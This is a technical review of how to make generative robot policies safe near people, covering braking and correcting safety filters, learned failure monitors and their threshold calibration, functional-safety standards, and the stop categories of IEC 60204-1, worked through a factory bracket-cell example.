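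Reachable sets can also show whether a contact could trap someone. Thumm and colleagues rule out trapping if the gap between the arm and a fixed surface is wider than the body part, or if every point on that part of the arm is moving away from the surface. Otherwise, the stricter energy limits apply. In the simulations with six people working close to the robot, the robot completed 93% of its normal movement with this distinction, up from 82% without it. Thumm and colleagues also pressed a real arm against a force gauge that imitates different body parts, and none of their measurements exceeded the limits.

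The method protects people only if it runs while the robot works. *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (2026) reports a factory deployment where engineers used the same framework to analyse the robot's motion near people. They found a peak energy of 0.295 joules, below the limits for the hand, arms and torso. Such an analysis is good evidence about the movements it covers, but a generative policy may later sample a faster one. The engineers also left the head out of their analysis, and 0.295 joules is well above the limit of 0.11 joules for the face.

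### Why a stored stop is always available

Römer and colleagues rely on a proof by induction, which Thumm and Althoff set out step by step. The arm starts at rest, which is a safe state. The proof then assumes that at some later step the arm has a stored stop that the program has found safe. The program checks the next piece of the intended path together with a new stop. If the check succeeds, the arm moves on and stores the new stop. If the check fails, the arm begins the old stop. Either way, the arm enters the next step with a safe way of coming to rest, so the same reasoning applies to every later step.

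The old stop is still valid even though the person will have moved since the program checked it, because the check allowed for every movement the person could make before the arm was at rest.

This argument is only as strong as its assumptions, and each of them can fail in a factory:

| Assumption | How it could fail in the bracket cell |
|---|---|
| A stationary arm is safe | The worker walks into the sharp bracket it is holding |
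| No part of the body moves faster than a set speed | The worker snatches at a falling part |
| The sensor locates the person within a known error and delay | The worker bends down behind the bin |
| The arm follows its path and brakes as calculated | The gripper has picked up something too heavy |
| The program knows every surface that could trap someone | Somebody has left a toolbox on the table |
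| Each check finishes on time | The computer freezes |

Thumm and Althoff use a speed limit of 2 m/s for every part of the body, while the later framework by Thumm and colleagues uses 1.6 m/s.

The assumption about the sensor is probably the hardest to satisfy. Thumm and colleagues followed people with a motion-tracking system, which few factories would install. *Vision-Based Safe Human-Robot Collaboration with Uncertainty Guarantees* (Thumm, Frei and colleagues, 2026) replaces that system with cameras. One neural network finds the person's joints in the images, and another predicts where they will be over the next 0.4 seconds. To allow for errors, the researchers used a technique called *conformal prediction*. They compared the predictions with recorded movements kept out of training, and made the region around each predicted joint large enough to contain the true position in 99.99% of those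 recordings. The median region was 7.6 times smaller than one calculated by assuming the person might move at 2 m/s in any direction.

The researchers then estimated how often a wrong prediction would hurt someone. They took the cases in which the prediction had failed, placed the person at random positions around a simulated robot 265 billion times, and found four contacts during movements the filter had approved. From this they calculated, with 99.999% confidence, that there would be fewer than 9.5 dangerous failures in ten million hours. The limit for performance level d is ten, so the prediction alone would use up 95% of it, leaving little for the controller and the drives. The estimate assumes that the person is in the robot's path for 2.3 minutes an hour, which is about the time taken by a seven-second tray swap every three minutes. Twice as many swaps would probably put the failure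 rate over the limit.

The paper describes its result as necessary but not sufficient for PL d, because the system has a single channel and no backup hardware. The system also takes 66 milliseconds to process an image, during which a hand moving at 2 m/s travels 13 centimetres. For now, a camera system like this belongs in the filter, backed by a safety-rated scanner.

### Where the simulated robot lost its success rate

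Römer and colleagues first tested PACS on three simulated tasks: lifting a block, moving a can, and fitting a square nut over a peg. They used *Human-Robot Gym* (2023), a simulator for robots that work near people, and added a ball that moved across the tabletop. The results table gives the share of 100 runs that succeeded on each task. "Single action" is a version of PACS that plans a separate movement for each action instead of one path for the whole chunk.

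| Controller | Lift | Can | Square | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe controller, no filter | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.74 | 0.91 |
| PACS with braking switched off ("OFF") | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.70 |
| Barrier function | 0.11 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.04 |
| Single action, SSM | 0.97 | 0.26 | 0.00 | 0.41 |
| Single action, PFL | 0.94 | 0.33 | 0.04 | 0.44 |
| PACS, SSM | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.69 |
| PACS, PFL | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.38 | 0.72 |

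Success seems to be about 20 percentage points lower with PACS than with the unsafe controller. The OFF row shows that the safety check is not the cause, because success is still only 0.70 when the program calculates the same path but never brakes. Switching the braking on changes average success by one or two points, which could easily be chance.

That leaves the steps before the safety check. In these simulations, the policy outputs gripper positions. The unsafe controller follows them directly, whereas all the other methods first convert them into joint angles. Römer and colleagues think small errors in this conversion, rather than the timed path, are the most likely reason for the drop on the nut task, where precision matters most.

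The simulation cannot confirm this, because the OFF mode includes both the conversion and the timed path. The unsafe controller also executed eight 50-millisecond actions from each chunk, while the settings listed for the simulated policy are two 100-millisecond actions. However, a test on the real arm supports the explanation. In that test, the policy output joint angles, so no conversion was necessary, and nobody was in the workspace, so the filter did not need to brake. The robot succeeded in 93% of runs both with and without the timed path, which cut the average duration from 25.2 to 21.7 seconds. A builder who plans to use this kind of filter should therefore train the policy to output joint angles.

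The barrier function went through the same conversion, so its 0.04 should be compared with 0.70 rather than 0.91. The gap is still large, at 0.66. The "68%" improvement in the paper's abstract is the percentage-point difference between 0.72 and 0.04.

### Three tasks close to a person

Römer and colleagues then ran tests on a real Franka arm. In the sorting task, the robot put two red blocks in a box while a person took three green ones from the same table, and no contact was allowed. In the handover task, it took a block from a person's hand. The energy limit was 0.265 joules for a free hand and 0.014 joules for a trapped one. In the feeding task, it put a fork into a mouth and pulled it out, with a limit of 0.001 joules to protect the eyes. An arm with an effective mass of 5.5 kg reaches that limit at about 2 centimetres a second. The measured feeding runs used a printed face with a hole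 for the mouth, and a real person took part only in a demonstration.

The handover task also tested SmolVLA, a small vision-language-action model that uses flow matching. Each row in the table covers 30 runs with the filter and 30 without:

| Task and policy | Success without filter | Success with PACS | Time in violation without filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting, diffusion | 77% | 80% | 67% |
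| Handover, diffusion | 100% | 97% | 32% |
| Handover, SmolVLA | 77% | 80% | 41% |
| Feeding, diffusion | 63% | 63% | 85% |

The robot never violated a limit with PACS, but every run without it contained at least one violation. A violation means that the arm had too much energy at a moment when it could have reached the person, not necessarily that it hit them. Still, the policies had clearly not learned from their 50 demonstrations per task to keep a safe distance or slow down near people.

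With 30 runs per row, the success rates are imprecise. The difference between 77% and 80% is one run, and a real loss of ten points could go unnoticed. The evidence for PACS over the barrier filter is stronger. On the sorting task, PACS succeeded in 80% of runs and the barrier filter in 43%, a gap that chance would rarely produce. Plots of the gripper's path show that the barrier filter pushed it out of the region covered by the demonstrations. The policy often failed to recover, and when it did recover, it usually needed a few seconds.

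### What one barrier function can and cannot prove

The comparison covers one barrier-function method, which other researchers had developed for food preparation. Römer and colleagues did not test a predictive filter or one that acts during sampling. The barrier method had a success rate of zero on two of the three simulated tasks, which suggests that it suited this setup badly. This result is weak evidence of how well a more carefully adapted barrier filter would do.

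Correcting filters have done much better in other tests. *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (2026) tested a filter that protects several parts of the arm. The policy completed 62.9% of its tasks without the filter and 61.4% with it, so the corrections caused no clear loss. The share of episodes with a completed task and no collision rose from 29.4% to 50.4%. The robot was still not safe, since collisions fell from 65.6% of episodes only to 27.3%. The setup differs too much from Römer's for a direct comparison, but the results show that leaving the path does not always ruin the task.

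An arm that brakes for an obstacle may stay stopped if the obstacle doesn't move. If the bracket worker left an empty box between the bin and the tray, PACS would stop the arm in front of it, and the arm might stand there until somebody removed the box. This problem did not appear in Römer's tests because the person in them always moved on. Römer and colleagues leave stationary and nearly stationary obstacles to future work.

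Random sampling may sometimes get a stopped arm moving again. *RAIL* (2024), an earlier filter for diffusion policies, rejects every plan for which it cannot find a safe backup. In one of its picking tasks, the policy repeatedly proposed unsafe plans until it produced one that the filter could approve. In a simulated maze, RAIL reached the goal in 95% of runs without touching a wall, while the unfiltered policy always reached the goal but collided on the way. But resampling helps only if the policy can generate another route, and the wait has no upper limit.

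*Predictive Safety Filter for Multi-Modal Learned Policies* (2026) makes better use of a policy's learned routes. Its filter receives all the likely routes with their probabilities and searches for a safe path that differs as little as possible from this distribution. If a policy might push the T-shaped block from the left or the right and a person is standing on the left, the filter could favour the right-hand route instead of bending the left-hand one into a path unlike any in the policy's training data. The filter must solve a nonlinear optimisation problem at every step. A diffusion policy also does not list its routes and their probabilities, so a builder would first have to estimate them from many samples.

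### Training the policy to cope with corrections

Another solution is to keep a correcting filter and train the policy to handle its corrections. Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026) propose one such method, InteR-VLA, in *Intervention-Robust VLA*. Römer and Schoellig, who also worked on PACS, contributed to it. The paper argues that braking cannot complete a task when the robot has to leave its planned path to get past an obstacle.

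The method changes only the demonstrations. For each task, the researchers recorded 50 ordinary demonstrations, then added 150 more that were all ordinary, all *diverse* or all *multi*. In the ordinary demonstrations, the operator took the direct route, and any obstacles were out of the way. In the *diverse* ones, nothing blocked the route, but the operator varied it, such as by following a curve or keeping to one side. In the *multi* ones, an obstacle blocked the route, and the operator went over it or around it on either side. The total was always 200, so any improvement had to come from the variety of the demonstrations rather than their number.

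The paper explains the expected benefit with a simple inequality. Let $p_0$ describe how often each situation occurs in ordinary demonstrations, $p_\nu$ the same for the additional ones, and $p_S$ for the robot at work with its filter. If the additional demonstrations make up a share $\beta$ of the total, the distance $D$ between the training data and the robot's actual situations satisfies:

$$D(\text{training}, p_S) \le (1-\beta)\,D(p_0, p_S) + \beta\,D(p_\nu, p_S)$$

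Here $D$ adds up the differences in frequency over all situations, so it runs from 0 for identical distributions to 2 for distributions with nothing in common. Suppose the distance is 1.6 for the ordinary demonstrations and 0.8 for the additional ones. With $\beta = 0.75$, as in these experiments, the mixture is at most 1.0 away. The inequality can't show which demonstrations will be closer, since nobody knows $p_S$ before the robot runs. Only experiments can determine that, and whether a smaller distance leads to more completed tasks.

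The researchers tested two vision-language-action models, $\pi_{0.5}$ and GR00T N1.5, on a real Franka arm. One task was to put a sponge in a basket, and the other was to close a drawer. An obstacle blocked the direct route in every run. The filter was a barrier function modelled on AEGIS. The table gives the share of 20 runs in which the robot completed the task without a collision:

| Demonstrations and filter | Sponge, $\pi_{0.5}$ | Sponge, GR00T | Drawer, $\pi_{0.5}$ | Drawer, GR00T |
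|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no filter | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Ordinary, with filter | 5% | 40% | 5% | 40% |
| Diverse, with filter | 65% | 75% | 75% | 70% |
| Multi, with filter | 75% | 75% | 90% | 90% |

The unfiltered robot hit the obstacle every time, although it sometimes finished the task. The filter's effect on task completion depended strongly on the model. With ordinary training, the filter cut the share of sponge tasks that $\pi_{0.5}$ completed from 30% to 5%, but GR00T completed 35% without the filter and 40% with it. The unfamiliar-state problem therefore depends partly on the policy, and builders should measure it on the model they plan to use before choosing a filter.

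The diverse demonstrations are more useful for a factory, because the operator does not need to know what will get in the way. They worked almost as well as the multi set. With obstacles of unfamiliar size, type or position, both sets beat ordinary training by at least 20 percentage points in every test. With 50 additional demonstrations instead of 150, $\pi_{0.5}$ completed 50% of its sponge runs safely after diverse training and 60% after multi training, compared with 5% after ordinary training. Some of the benefit carried over between tasks. When the researchers combined 100 multi demonstrations of the sponge task with 100 ordinary ones of the drawer task, safe success on the drawer rose from 5% to 65%.

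Training could not replace the filter. With the filter switched off, $\pi_{0.5}$ avoided collisions on the sponge task in 80% of runs after diverse training and 65% after multi training. With unfamiliar obstacles, these rates fell to 50% and 35%.

With the filter on, the robot had no collisions in any of the 240 runs summarized in the table, but the obstacle never moved, so these runs provide almost no evidence about a person who reaches across. Huang and colleagues did not test a braking filter alongside their own, so their objection to braking rests on reasoning alone. That reasoning is sound for an object that stays where it is, but weaker for a worker who will be gone in seven seconds.

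### Which filter suits which situation

In the bracket cell, the worker comes and goes while the bin and the tray stay in place, so braking is the better first choice. If people often leave things on the table, the builder could add a correcting filter for objects only and record some demonstrations with varied routes. The program would then check the corrected path for people and brake along it. None of these studies tested that combination, so the builder would need to measure how often the robot completes the task with it.

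| Situation | Braking on the path | Correcting the path |
|---|---|---|
| A person crosses the path and leaves | The arm waits and continues; 80% success in Römer's sorting task | The policy may not recover; 43% in the same task |
| An object stays on the path | The arm may wait until someone removes it | The arm goes round it; 65–90% safe success with varied demonstrations, 5–40% with ordinary ones |
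| Someone works beside the arm for long periods | Slow if it uses the fixed distance formula (15% of planned speed in Parma's simulation), much faster if it allows gentle contact | Faster (81% in the same simulation), but the arm may miss some of its target points |
| Someone walks towards a stationary arm | The arm stays where it is | The arm can retreat if it has room |
| Fixtures and walls surround the arm | The arm keeps to positions the policy chose | Every fixture and every part of the arm needs its own barrier |
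| Nobody can record new demonstrations | Suitable if the policy does not rely on speed measurements | Depends on the model, so measure success with the filter on first |

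## Watching for failures that motion limits do not catch

Suppose somebody leaves a small knife in the bin of the bracket cell. The robot picks it up, moves it at a permitted speed, keeps its distance from the worker and lays it in the tray. The knife weighs less than a bracket, so it does not trigger the payload limit. The next person who reaches into the tray may get cut, even though the filter and the safety controller both worked as designed.

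An outdated camera image can also cause harm while the robot stays within its motion limits. If the image freezes just before the worker takes the full tray away, the policy still receives an image showing the tray and releases a bracket where the tray used to be. The rule that the gripper opens only over the bin or the tray doesn't prevent this, because the safety controller checks the gripper's position and not whether a tray is there.

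A generative policy also produces an action chunk for any input, and a chunk sampled from unfamiliar input can be as smooth as a good one. For example, if a new supplier's brackets have an extra flange, the robot may smoothly carry out its usual grip and leave a sharp edge sticking out.

A *learned monitor* is a trained model that estimates at run time whether the policy is failing or facing an unfamiliar situation. How many of these failures it catches depends on what it measures and the alarm threshold engineers set.

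### What a monitor can measure

Consecutive action chunks usually overlap. If a chunk contains 16 actions and the robot executes six before the policy samples again, the new chunk covers the other ten moments a second time. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ActProbe*, measure how much the two versions differ:

$$\mathrm{TCE}_t = \frac{1}{(H-s)\,D}\sum_{i=0}^{H-s-1}\lVert a_{t+i\mid t-s} - a_{t+i\mid t}\rVert^2$$

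Here $H$ is the number of actions in a chunk, $s$ the number executed, and $D$ the number of values in each action. The two terms are the old and new plans for the same moment. A value that stays large means the policy keeps revising its plan. ActProbe feeds this value into a small neural network that outputs a probability of failure. The network also takes in the overall size of the commanded movements, which often grows before a failure. ActProbe needs no access to the policy's internals and adds about three milliseconds per chunk.

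Disagreement between two chunks can be harmless, since a policy that can push a T-shaped block from either side may change sides before touching it. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) describes Sentinel, a monitor that compares distributions of possible movements instead of two single chunks. Sentinel also uses a vision-language model to check whether the task is progressing, which could catch a robot that steadily repeats a useless movement.

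Other monitors score how unfamiliar the input is. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) presents FIPER, which uses one network with fixed random weights and another that has learned to imitate it on familiar observations. The imitation is poor on unfamiliar scenes, so the size of the error serves as the score. FIPER also samples several action chunks from the same observation and measures how widely they scatter. *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (2025) trains its monitor on successful runs alone, so a factory would not have to collect failures first. The drawback of scoring unfamiliarity is that a harmless change, such as a new lamp above the table, may raise the score more than a dangerous one, such as a knife in the bin.

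A third approach reads the policy's internal features, the numbers its network computes as it turns images into movements. *SAFE* (2025) takes them from the final layer and trains a small network to predict failure. Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing*, train their monitor, VLA-TuG, only on the part of each failed run before the failure. They reason that later data would teach it to recognise runs that have already failed instead of runs that are about to fail. VLA-TuG also predicts which of ten types of failure is coming, such as a bad grasp, and takes less than a millisecond per step.

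The failures in these training sets are runs in which the robot did not complete its task. If the robot lays the knife in the tray, a person labelling the run may count it as a success, and a monitor trained on such labels would not learn to flag it. A monitor that uses the same camera as the robot also has difficulty detecting frozen images, because they resemble normal ones. Checking a timestamp on each image catches that fault without any learning.

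### Setting the alarm threshold

All these monitors produce a score, and engineers have to choose the value that triggers an alarm. ActProbe uses conformal prediction, the technique that Thumm, Frei and colleagues applied to human movement. The engineers record $n$ successful runs that played no part in the training, note the highest score in each, and sort these scores from lowest to highest. For a target false-alarm rate $\alpha$, the threshold is the score in position $k$:

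$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$$

With 50 runs and a target of 15%, $k$ is 44, so six of the recorded runs scored higher than the threshold. If future successful runs resemble the recorded ones, on average no more than 15% of them will trigger an alarm. A stricter target requires more data. To keep the average to at most one false alarm in 1,000 successful runs, the engineers must record at least 999 successful runs.

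Scores can rise and fall during normal work, for example when the gripper first touches a part. *FailureSpot* (2026) therefore uses a threshold that changes during the run, again calibrated on successful runs.

Such a threshold limits false alarms but gives no guarantee about missed failures. Podolinsky and colleagues calibrate for both, which requires recorded failures in which someone has marked when things went wrong. Their program tests a series of thresholds and keeps those that, at a chosen confidence level, hold the false alarm rate below one limit and the early detection rate above another. A detection is early if the alarm comes no later than the moment the mistake becomes obvious or a person would step in.

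### How many failures the monitors catch

Huang and colleagues compared ActProbe with earlier monitors in simulation, on tasks missing from the monitors' training data. They gave each monitor only the first quarter of each run. They reported the AUC, the probability that a monitor scores a random failed run higher than a random successful one, so guessing gives 50%.

The last column gives a rough estimate of the detection rate, calculated from the AUC. The estimate is based on the assumptions that the scores of failed and successful runs follow bell curves of equal width, and that the threshold is set so that 15% of successful runs trigger a false alarm.

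| Monitor | What it measures | AUC | Estimated share of failures detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| ActProbe | Disagreement between chunks and size of movements | 74% | 45% |
| LogpZO, from *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* | Unfamiliarity | 61% | 26% |
| SAFE, simpler version | Internal features | 65% | 31% |
| Guessing | Nothing | 50% | 15% |

The comparison comes from ActProbe's developers, so it may favour their monitor. In a separate test with the policy $\pi_{0.5}$ on seven unseen tasks, their reproduction of FIPER scored 71% and ActProbe scored 72%. LogpZO scored 67% with the same policy and simulator, so combining unfamiliarity with the scatter of sampled chunks, as FIPER does, may help a little.

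In the bracket cell, a placement takes ten seconds. An alarm in the first quarter would come at least 7.5 seconds before the end, leaving plenty of time to stop the arm unless the harm happens early. False alarms are the larger problem. At the failure rate of the Mercedes pilot, about 14 placements an hour fail and 346 succeed. At ActProbe's estimated rates, the monitor would catch six or seven of the failures and raise about 52 false alarms. About one alarm in nine would be real, and if each alarm stopped the cell for 30 seconds, the cell would stand still for almost half of every hour. A stricter threshold would reduce the stops but miss more failures.

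Moving from simulation to a real robot was harder still. Huang and colleagues tested the simulation-trained ActProbe on a Unitree humanoid that had to pick up a pear or a milk carton. ActProbe correctly raised an alarm on a failure or stayed silent on a success in 11 of 24 runs, compared with five for SAFE and one for a chunk-disagreement monitor. But the better of two fixed strategies, always raising the alarm or never raising it, would have been right in at least 12. The test was demanding because the monitors had been trained on a different robot, and calibration runs on the humanoid might have helped a great deal.

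VLA-TuG probably comes closest to a usable guarantee. On familiar tasks, it met its targets for both false alarms and early detection in every run where calibration found a valid threshold. Other monitors met both in 57–71% of such runs. On unseen tasks, VLA-TuG met the false-alarm target in 40–86% of such runs, compared with 0–21% for the others. The paper's abstract applies the 86% to missed failures as well, but its list of contributions mentions only false alarms.

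Even in the best of these results, the calibration is valid only for situations like the recorded ones, but a monitor matters most when the situation has changed. Better networks may not remove this weakness. A builder should therefore recalibrate the monitor after any change of product, camera or policy, and treat its stated rates as unproven until then.

### Or's checks before a movement

The monitors estimate whether the policy is about to fail. The review *Silent Failures in Physical AI* (Or, 2026) starts instead from the question of whether the system has enough evidence to allow a particular movement. It recommends an independent authorisation layer, in which Or has a commercial interest as founder and chief executive of STATE16, a company in this field.

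The review defines a *silent failure* as a case in which the system authorises an action although the action is invalid in the true state of the world, or although the evidence is insufficient. In symbols, the failure indicator $F_t$ is 1 if:

$$\rho_t = \text{authorise} \quad\text{and}\quad (M_t = 0 \;\text{ or }\; V_t = 0)$$

Here $\rho_t$ is the system's decision, $M_t$ is 1 if the action is valid in the true state, and $V_t$ is 1 if the evidence suffices. By this definition, a valid action can still be a silent failure if the evidence for it was insufficient, as when the arm acts on a frozen image and the tray happens to be where the image shows it. The definition therefore counts near misses, which is useful because they are far more common than injuries.

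Or divides the decision into seven checks, listed here with examples from the bracket cell:

| Check | Question | In the bracket cell |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic validity | Does the action fit the task and what people intended? | The robot moves brackets, not knives |
| State validity | Is the system's picture of the scene reliable enough? | The camera image is recent and the lens is clear |
| Physical feasibility | Can the robot do this within its physical limits? | The arm can brake with this load |
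| Spatial and operational validity | Is the action allowed here and at this stage? | The gripper opens only over the bin or the tray |
| Temporal validity | Will the action stay safe until it is over? | The worker cannot reach the arm before it stops |
| Fallback authority | What happens instead if the answer is no? | The arm makes a protective stop |
| Auditability | Can someone reconstruct the decision later? | A log stores the command, the sensor readings and the reason for each stop |

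A containment layer already covers much of this list with measured limits. A learned monitor could add most to the semantic check and the state check.

The review illustrates the state check with a mobile robot in a warehouse aisle. The robot moves at 1.2 m/s, takes 0.25 seconds to react, brakes at 1.6 m/s² and keeps a margin of 0.2 metres. Its stopping distance is:

$$1.2 \times 0.25 + \frac{1.2^2}{2 \times 1.6} + 0.2 = 0.95\ \text{m}$$

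A hidden pallet in an aisle reduces the clearance the robot can rely on to 0.8 metres, but an outdated map still marks the aisle as free. The policy proposes a shortcut through the aisle. A filter for harmful instructions lets "move to the target pallet" pass, and the motion controller accepts the speed because it uses the same map. According to Or, the system should block or change the command. Slowing to about 1 m/s would be enough.

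The formula applies only to stationary objects. A person walking towards the robot covers another 1.6 metres in the one second it needs to react and stop, so the robot would need about 2.55 metres of clearance. A safety-rated scanner on the robot would also interrupt the sequence of events as soon as the pallet came into view, because the scanner does not depend on the map.

The review offers no evidence that the seven checks together prevent more harm than existing safeguards, because Or did not build or test an authorisation layer. One of its proposed measures deserves wider use. It counts an intervention only if the decision comes while the movement can still be prevented, whereas an ordinary detection rate also counts alarms that come too late.

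### A margin that grows with the age of the evidence

A vision-language model can interpret a scene, for example by recognizing a human hand. Panpatil, Singh and colleagues (2026) point out in *EgoSafetyBench* that such a guard must also not intervene in routine activity that merely looks alarming. The model is also slow to answer, and a hand may enter the scene just after the model has reported an empty table.

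A preprint from August 2026 addresses this delay. A small model examines images of the table and counts the human hands. The controller turns the answer into a belief $p$, between 0 and 1, that the object in the arm's way is a person. As the answer ages, the belief drifts towards a cautious default $p_\infty$:

$$p(\Delta) = p_\infty + (p_0 - p_\infty)\,e^{-\Delta/\tau}$$

Here $p_0$ is the belief just after the answer, $\Delta$ is the answer's age, and $\tau$ sets how fast the belief drifts toward a default. The higher the belief, the larger the margin of distance the arm keeps. Suppose $p_0$ is 0.1 after a "no hands" answer, the default is 0.6 and $\tau$ is one second. After one second, the belief has risen to about 0.42, which would add 15 millimetres to the margin on the small Niryo arm used in the experiments. If no new answer comes, the belief eventually passes a threshold at which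 the arm stops. After a "hand" answer, the margin shrinks over time, but only down to the cautious default.

The researchers compared this rule with two simpler ones. One controller always assumed that an obstacle was a person, so when a box was in the way, it did not move until somebody removed the box. Another controller trusted the latest answer, however old. It delivered its load in all six of its runs on the real arm, but in one of them the tool entered the area that the camera had marked as occupied. With the ageing rule, the tool stayed out of that area in all three runs, and the arm delivered its load in two. In the third, the arm stopped because the box was too close to the destination.

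These runs cannot show that the ageing rule caused the difference, because only that rule had an extra 12-millimetre buffer, and the intrusion followed a brief loss of tracking that left the small margin no room for error. A simplified simulation better separates the effects of the rule and the buffer. When neither rule had a buffer, the ageing margin was significantly safer than trusting the latest answer in cases where an object turned out to be a person between two answers, but the difference disappeared when both had the same buffer.

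The vision-language model was correct on all 20 test images, ten of which showed a hand. But the researchers had used the same images to choose the model and the question it was asked, and ten successes out of ten are compatible with missing more than a quarter of hands. The program also treated an unreadable answer as "no hands", and it measured an answer's age from when the model finished instead of when the camera took the picture. Both errors make the margin too small. They are easy to correct, but they show how a safeguard can fail in the ordinary code around the learned model.

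For the bracket cell, the rule is useful only as an addition to the separation distance. The rule's margins are a few centimetres, while the distance formula keeps a stopped arm from restarting within 49 centimetres of a person. The required distance may increase when the evidence is older, but should never decrease because of a fresh "no hands" answer.

### Can a learned monitor count as a safety function?

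For now, a builder should assume that a failure monitor cannot meet PL d. If a monitor misses one hazard in 20 and a hazard occurs once an hour, it misses an average of 0.05 hazards an hour. That is 50,000 times the PL d limit of 0.000001 dangerous failures an hour.

The PL d figure covers breakdowns such as a stuck relay, whereas the miss rate describes how often a working monitor fails to recognise a hazard, so comparing them is useful only for scale. If one hazard arose every hour, a monitor that missed no more than one in a million hours would have to recognise all but one in a million hazards. Showing this with 95% confidence would require about three million independent test hazards without a miss, and at one an hour these would take more than 340 years to occur.

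Refusing all credit to learned perception also has a drawback, because a laser scanner cannot distinguish a knife from a bracket, whereas a monitor that caught 19 knives out of 20 would prevent most of the injuries. IEC 61508 accepts a similar calculation for safety functions that are needed no more than once a year, which it grades by how often they fail when needed. A failure rate of one in 20 falls within the range for SIL 1, the lowest grade. A hazard that arises every hour is far outside that category, and even SIL 1 requires evidence about how engineers developed and tested the software. But for rare hazards, the gap is much smaller than the factor of 50,000 suggests.

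Supporters of safety-rated learned perception can also point to progress. The camera system by Thumm, Frei and colleagues stayed just within the PL d limit for prediction errors, though it lacked a second channel. NVIDIA wants to extend its safety work on cars to robots and cites more than 18,000 engineering years and over 30 certificates and assessment reports. These numbers reflect effort, and some of the methods probably carry over, but to rely on a monitor, a builder needs its miss rate for a defined hazard under defined conditions.

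ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report on functional safety and AI, leaves open the possibility of using AI in safety functions. It sorts AI components into those that can meet existing functional-safety standards, those that need additional methods, and those for which no known methods are sufficient. It also distinguishes AI that performs a safety function from AI that is separated well enough that it cannot affect one. A policy behind a containment layer should belong in the separated group, while a monitor that must recognise knives to protect people would be performing a safety function. The report gives only guidance, but the successor project, ISO/IEC TS 22440, aims to supply requirements as well as guidance and worked examples. Even with such a specification, European law may require a third party to assess a learned safety function.

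Neither the monitor nor the filter counts as a risk reduction measure in the bracket cell's risk assessment, so the cell needs a physical safeguard against the knife, such as a feeder with a slot that only a bracket fits through.

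## Specifying how the robot stops and restarts

Most safeguards in a containment layer end by stopping the arm. A specification that only requires "a stop" leaves open whether the motors stay powered, what happens to the bracket in the gripper, and what the arm does when it restarts.

### Three kinds of stop

IEC 60204-1, the standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three stop categories:

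| Category | How the arm stops | Power afterwards | What holds the arm still |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The power goes off at once and the brakes close | Off | Brakes |
| 1 | The drives slow the arm, then the power goes off | Off | Brakes |
| 2 | The drives slow the arm | On | Motors |

A category 0 stop cuts power to the motors, so they cannot drive the arm into anybody. But Universal Robots' *Glossary* explains that each joint then brakes as fast as it can, so the arm may leave its path, whereas a category 1 stop keeps it on the path. An arm that was about to pass beside the worker's hand could swing into it. Rainbow Robotics' *Stop Category* also warns that category 0 stops wear out the joint brakes. With a tray swap every three minutes, the bracket cell makes 20 protective stops an hour, or about 40,000 a year on a single eight-hour shift.

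Category 1 avoids the swerve, but the robot has to power up again after every stop. Category 2 is therefore better for the ordinary protective stop in the bracket cell, because the arm stays on its path with its motors on. The cell can follow the scheme Universal Robots uses, with category 2 for protective stops, category 1 for the emergency stop, and category 0 for faults and exceeded safety limits. IEC 60204-1 normally requires an emergency stop to end with the power off, which rules out category 2 for that function.

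A category 2 stop leaves the motors powered while the worker reaches for the tray under the arm, so the safety controller has to monitor the standstill and trigger a category 0 stop if a joint moves. Suppose a fault accelerates the arm at 2.5 m/s² and the brakes take hold after 0.15 seconds. The gripper will have reached 0.375 m/s, slightly above the 0.36 m/s limit for the loaded arm and a trapped hand, and travelled 5.6 cm by the time it stops. The 0.15 seconds includes the time to detect a person, which standstill monitoring does not need. If the brakes take hold after 0.05 seconds, the gripper reaches only 0.125 m/s and moves about 6 millimetres. The padded gripper is still necessary because 0.125 m/s is too fast for a sharp edge.

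Schneider Electric's *Definitions*, a page for one of the company's drives, does not classify the controlled slowing before a category 1 power cut as safety-relevant. If the drive fails to slow the arm and a timer cuts the power after half a second, an arm moving at 1 m/s travels 50 cm before the brakes start to act, compared with 20 cm for the whole controlled stop. The builder should either have the safety controller check that the arm is slowing or use the longer distance in the separation formula.

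Robot makers must now provide more of what this calculation needs. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026) compares the old and new editions of ISO 10218. The 2025 edition of Part 1 covers monitored standstill and functions that limit stopping time and distance. If a robot lacks these limiting functions, its maker must measure stopping performance at 33, 66 and 100% of maximum speed, load and reach. These measurements now include category 2 stops.

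### When stopping creates a hazard

In four situations, a stop can leave someone in danger or even cause the injury:

| Situation | Danger after the stop | Safe state | Hardware that holds it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The arm has clamped a hand | The arm keeps pressing | The hand is free and the arm cannot sink | Brakes that a person can release by hand, with a counterweight or support for the arm |
| The gripper holds a load in the air | The load falls | The load rests on a surface, or the gripper holds it securely | Spring-closed jaws, or a vacuum tank with a non-return valve |
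| The arm holds a part against a running grinding belt | The part overheats or the belt throws it out | The belt is still and the part is clear of it | A brake on the belt and a spring slide that pulls the part back |
| A robot has to balance | The robot falls over | The robot stands still in balance, or rests in a posture it can hold without power | For balance, its motors, battery and control computer; for rest, its frame |

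A hand clamped by the robot stays clamped in all three stop categories, because either the brakes or the motors hold the arm in place. Releasing the brakes helps only if the arm does not then sink onto the hand. Colleagues also need to know how to release the arm. Hackaday's *How Industrial Robot Safety Was Written In Blood* (2026) recounts the 1981 death of Kenji Urada, a maintenance worker in Japan. His colleagues did not know how to turn off the robot that was crushing him, although opening the safety fence would have turned it off.

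Nobody finds and presses a brake release within half a second, so providing one does not justify relaxing the force limit for a trapped hand. The spring that keeps the gripper closed during a power cut can also trap a finger, so the jaws need a manual release too.

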